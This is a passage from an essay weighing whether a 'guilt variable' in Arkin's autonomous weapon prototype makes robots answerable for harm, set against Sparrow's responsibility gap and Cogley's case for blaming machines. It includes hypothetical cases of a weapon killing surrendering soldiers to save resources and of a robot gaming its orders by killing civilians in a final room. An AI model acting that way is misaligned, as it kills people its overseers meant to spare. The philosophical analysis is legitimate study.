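Arkin and Sharkey are closer than they seem. Sharkey accepts that describing robots as if they were people can be harmless "in casual conversations in the lab", but he worries about what funders, lawmakers and reporters hear. Arkin's group could have kept "guilt" in their papers to show where the idea came from and used a plainer name everywhere else, including the operator's screen and the reports to the Army, so that the people least likely to read the footnote would not need it.

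## Whether a guilt variable could make a robot answerable for harm

When a soldier kills people he should have spared, a court can try him, and the relatives of the dead can learn his name. When an autonomous weapon kills such people, there may be nobody to try. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thought this was reason enough not to use such weapons. A guilt variable might seem to help, because it links the harm to the robot that caused it.

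### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its software correctly detects that they want to surrender but attacks anyway, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

Sparrow considered three candidates for the blame. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. If the weapon learns from experience, it may also do things its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander is a better candidate, since an officer who orders an artillery strike answers for shells that land in the wrong place. But the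 more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choices.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine. Sparrow argues that holding someone responsible means treating them as a fit subject for punishment or reward, and that punishment must make the wrongdoer suffer in a way we take seriously. A victim's relative would not be satisfied to hear that the robot was "suffering" because nobody had oiled its gears. A robot that could suffer in the right way would matter morally as much as a human soldier, so sending it to war would no longer spare anyone.

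Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make too many of their own decisions for their commanders to control them but understand too little to deserve punishment. He thinks a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that otherwise we treat our enemies "like vermin". He accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody answerable.

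By Sparrow's own account, the commander who sends out Arkin's robot is probably responsible for what it does. Sparrow compared the autonomous weapons already in use to artillery, and Arkin's robot applies rules that people wrote and does not learn during a mission.

The guilt variable would not help much with a more independent robot either. Suppose the aircraft in Sparrow's example had an ethical adaptor. The variable would stay at zero if the software had predicted the deaths, or if it had missed the surrender and counted the dead as fighters.

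### Arkin's answer

Arkin wrote in 2007 that "the robot is off the hook regarding responsibility". Two years later, Arkin and colleagues supported this with a standard from the Nuremberg trials. A soldier who had followed orders could escape blame only if he also believed that the act was legal and moral, and that it was the only morally reasonable thing to do. A robot would meet these conditions fairly easily, because its "beliefs" are entries in its software that people can inspect. Responsibility then falls on the people who designed, deployed and commanded it.

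Arkin's group excluded learning robots from this argument. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias had described a "responsibility gap" that arises when a machine learns and its operator can no longer predict what it will do. The group meant to avoid this gap by allowing changes to the robot's ethical rules only between missions and with the operator's knowledge.

The group also replied that people do not generally consider the partly independent weapons already in service unethical. This does little to weaken Sparrow's argument, because he had already exempted them. The two sides disagree more directly about anti-personnel mines. Arkin's group thought mines are wrong because they cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, while Sparrow thought part of the wrong is that nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies.

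### The argument for blaming the machine

The essay in The Gradient that defines "machine guilt" is the philosopher Zac Cogley's reply to Sparrow. Cogley defends the idea that a robot could itself deserve blame, which Sparrow and Arkin both reject.

Cogley first argues that fixed rules are not enough for a robot to work among people, because people are too unpredictable. Even supermarket self-checkout machines need someone standing by. The robot would have to learn, and people learn how to behave partly from other people's criticism, so a useful robot would have to understand blame and respond to it. It would also make mistakes, so it would need machine guilt, which need not be painful, to make it revise its understanding of the situation.

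He thinks engineers could eventually build such a robot. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, learned patterns that nobody had written into it. A similar program could train on recordings of battles after people had scored the possible actions as right or wrong.

On Cogley's account, people deserve blame when blaming them can serve its purposes, which are to mark an act as wrong and to prompt the wrongdoer to admit it. A robot that did something wrong, revised its understanding and told its critics so would therefore deserve blame, though only within the kind of work it was trained for.

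People defend punishment because it deters, restores trust, expresses condemnation or teaches. Cogley argues that if punishing humans does these things, disabling or destroying a robot to condemn what it did could do them too. He calls this "punishment*" because real punishment has to harm someone and his robot cannot suffer. He counts the lack of suffering as an advantage. If pain is justified only because people need it to learn, a robot that learns without it is better, and if we simply enjoy hurting wrongdoers, we should not try to satisfy that desire.

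Cogley cites Arkin's software as an early example of ethical decision-making with moral emotions, but it falls well short of what he asks for.

| What Cogley's argument requires | The 2009 prototype |
|---|---|
| Represents that it did something wrong | Partly, by recording that the harm exceeded the prediction |
| Represents how serious the wrong was | Yes, as a number |
| Changes how it judges later actions | No |
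| Responds to criticism | Only through an operator term that the published calculation leaves out |
| Tells its critics that it is changing | No |

The third row matters most. After losing its bombs, the simulated helicopter kept estimating harm the same way and again killed more noncombatants than predicted. A robot with machine guilt should have approached the second strike differently.

Cogley thinks it would be wrong to send a sophisticated robot among civilians if it could not revise its judgements in this way. For today's weapons and those of the near future, he requires only that they put civilians at less risk than an army of humans would, and at as little risk as the technology allows. The prototype most likely belongs with these simpler weapons, so even on Cogley's view the robot itself does not deserve the blame.

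The argument also has a problem, because Cogley admits that designers could build a robot that corrected itself as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong. Punishing this robot would teach it nothing that a message could not, so the punishment would benefit only the people watching.

His position is also hard to combine with Arkin's. Cogley's robot deserves blame because it learns from criticism and makes choices that nobody programmed. Arkin's group ruled out that kind of learning so that people would remain answerable. As a robot gets better at revising its own judgement, its commander can more easily say that he could not have known what it would do.

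### Whether losing weapons is a punishment

*Punishing Robots*, another reply to Sparrow, separates four purposes of punishment: incapacitation, rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. Switching a robot off incapacitates it, and reprogramming or retraining it rehabilitates it. A commander could deter it by building a penalty into its orders. For example, he could tell it to clear a house of enemy fighters and add that, if it kills any unarmed person, there is a 90% chance that he will declare the mission a failure. The robot would then kill an unarmed person only if its chance of success without doing so were below 10%.

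Deterrence of this kind has gaps. In one example from the paper, a robot is allowed to kill up to three unarmed people while it clears four rooms, each with three civilians inside. If it clears the first three rooms without killing anyone, it could throw grenades into the last one and still obey its orders. To prevent this, a person would have to tighten the orders as the mission went on.

Retribution, making a wrongdoer suffer because he deserves it, is the only purpose of punishment that a robot without feelings cannot serve. The author considers it much less important than the soldiers' lives that robots might save, and notes that countries often give up retribution for peace, as the Allies did when they granted Emperor Hirohito immunity.

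Taking away the helicopter's bombs serves only the first of these purposes, and only until the mission ends. It does not rehabilitate the robot, because Arkin's group had not built the after-action review that might have corrected the robot's rules. It also does not deter the robot, which does not act to keep its weapons.

So the loss of weapons is a precaution, not a punishment or a repair, much like a police force taking an officer's gun while it investigates a shooting. It also fails Sparrow's test for punishment. He wrote that if we punished a machine and then learned that another weapon had dropped the bomb, we should feel that we had wronged the machine and owed it something. If the operator of Arkin's helicopter learned the same thing, he would only need to reset the variable to zero.

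### What the families are owed

Sparrow thinks the relatives of the dead are entitled to know why they died, including who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. Arkin's system could supply part of the answer if it kept the governor's prediction, the evidence behind it and the later count of the dead. The guilt variable would add almost nothing, because a family would learn very little from hearing that it had risen from 0 to 57.75. If the governor had predicted the deaths, the variable would not have risen, but the family would be just as entitled to an explanation.

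Families may also want someone to acknowledge that the death mattered and, if it was wrong, to apologise. An apology is more convincing when the person making it gives something up, as with O'Connor's cupcake thief. The robot is no worse off without its bombs, but the army loses some firepower. An army that told a family which weapons it had taken out of use, and why, might be easier to believe than one that only expressed regret. The apology would come from the army rather than the robot, and the published design includes no way of telling the family anything.

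Sparrow later argued that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for the enemy, or even show disrespect. *Robots and Respect* (2016) argues in reply that they are no different from accepted weapons in this way. That seems right about the weapon itself, since an artillery shell cannot respect anyone either. The respect then has to come from the people who use the weapon, through the care they take beforehand and their willingness to answer for its use afterwards.

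### The operator's signature

Arkin told the Army that one aim of the project was to build accountability into these systems from the start. His group assigned it to several people, including whoever writes the rules of engagement, whoever translates them into a form the software can use, and the operator who types his name before the mission. If two officers override the governor so that the robot can fire, the group treats the robot as an extension of the soldier, and the officers accept all the responsibility. The group quoted Walzer's remark that if there are recognisable war crimes, "there must be recognizable criminals", but thought it naive to expect the responsibility advisor to solve every problem.

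Investigators can use a signature to identify whom to question, but it does not show that the signer controlled what happened. Sparrow objected that an officer might be punished for something he could not have prevented. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone could agree in advance to answer for the machine in exchange for the prestige of his office, even if nothing but this agreement connected him to its actions.

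Consent makes this arrangement fairer to the person who takes the blame. It suits a general better than it suits Arkin's operator, who gets little prestige for the job and may not feel free to refuse. But the arrangement gives the families less than Sparrow thinks they are owed, because a person who has agreed to take the blame may have no reasons to give them for the death.

The guilt variable could be useful here because the people in charge could use it as a warning. Before the helicopter's first strike, the operator could truthfully say that he had no reason to doubt the governor's predictions. After the strike, the variable stood at 57.75, which gave him a reason. If he let the helicopter attack again and it killed more people than predicted, he could hardly claim that nobody could have known. An officer who lifted the restriction after such a warning would have even less of an excuse.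 For this to work, the system would have to show the operator the reading at once and record when he saw it.

### Where people put the blame

The worry is that people will blame the "guilty" robot instead of the person who signed. Moshkina and Arkin's opinion survey for the project helps somewhat in judging this. They asked who would be responsible for a lethal error by a soldier, by a robot under a soldier's control and by an autonomous robot. The table gives the percentage of respondents who held each party significantly or very significantly responsible.

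| Party | Soldier's error | Error by a robot under a soldier's control | Error by an autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soldier | 86 | 89 | Not asked |
| Higher-level military | 71 | 68 | 77 |
| Politicians | 44 | 48 | 58 |
| Robot designer | Not asked | 40 | 71 |
| The robot itself | Not asked | 18 | 41 |

Moshkina and Arkin's conclusions, and Arkin's report to the Army, round the share who held the autonomous robot responsible to 40%. Another 41% thought it was not responsible at all. People with military experience were the least likely to blame it (33%), and the general public the most likely (45%).

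These answers give no sign that respondents blamed people less because they blamed the robot. Respondents rated each party separately, and when control passed from the soldier to the robot, they blamed the commanders, designers and politicians more as well. But Moshkina and Arkin didn't ask about a soldier in control of the autonomous robot, because by their definition there wasn't one. So we can't tell from the survey whether blaming the robot would reduce the blame on the operator, whose name Arkin's system would later put on the form.

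The respondents also hadn't heard of a robot with a guilt level, though people can blame a robot without one. Cogley describes a 2012 experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game and wrongly insisted that the players had lost. 65% of the players held it accountable to some degree, while nobody held a vending machine accountable.

Cogley finds this reassuring. The philosopher John Danaher had worried that people who could not satisfy their wish to punish a robot might instead punish its programmers or manufacturers, even careful ones. If people are content to punish the robot, they are less likely to punish innocent humans.

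A guilt variable would also make it easier for guilty humans to escape blame. An army could announce that it had disarmed the drone because of its guilt level, and the public might stop asking who had sent it there. Cogley would also punish commanders and programmers who had acted wrongly, but someone has to investigate them first. The army could make an investigation easier by reporting the guilt level as a warning to a named operator, along with when the operator received it and what the operator did next.
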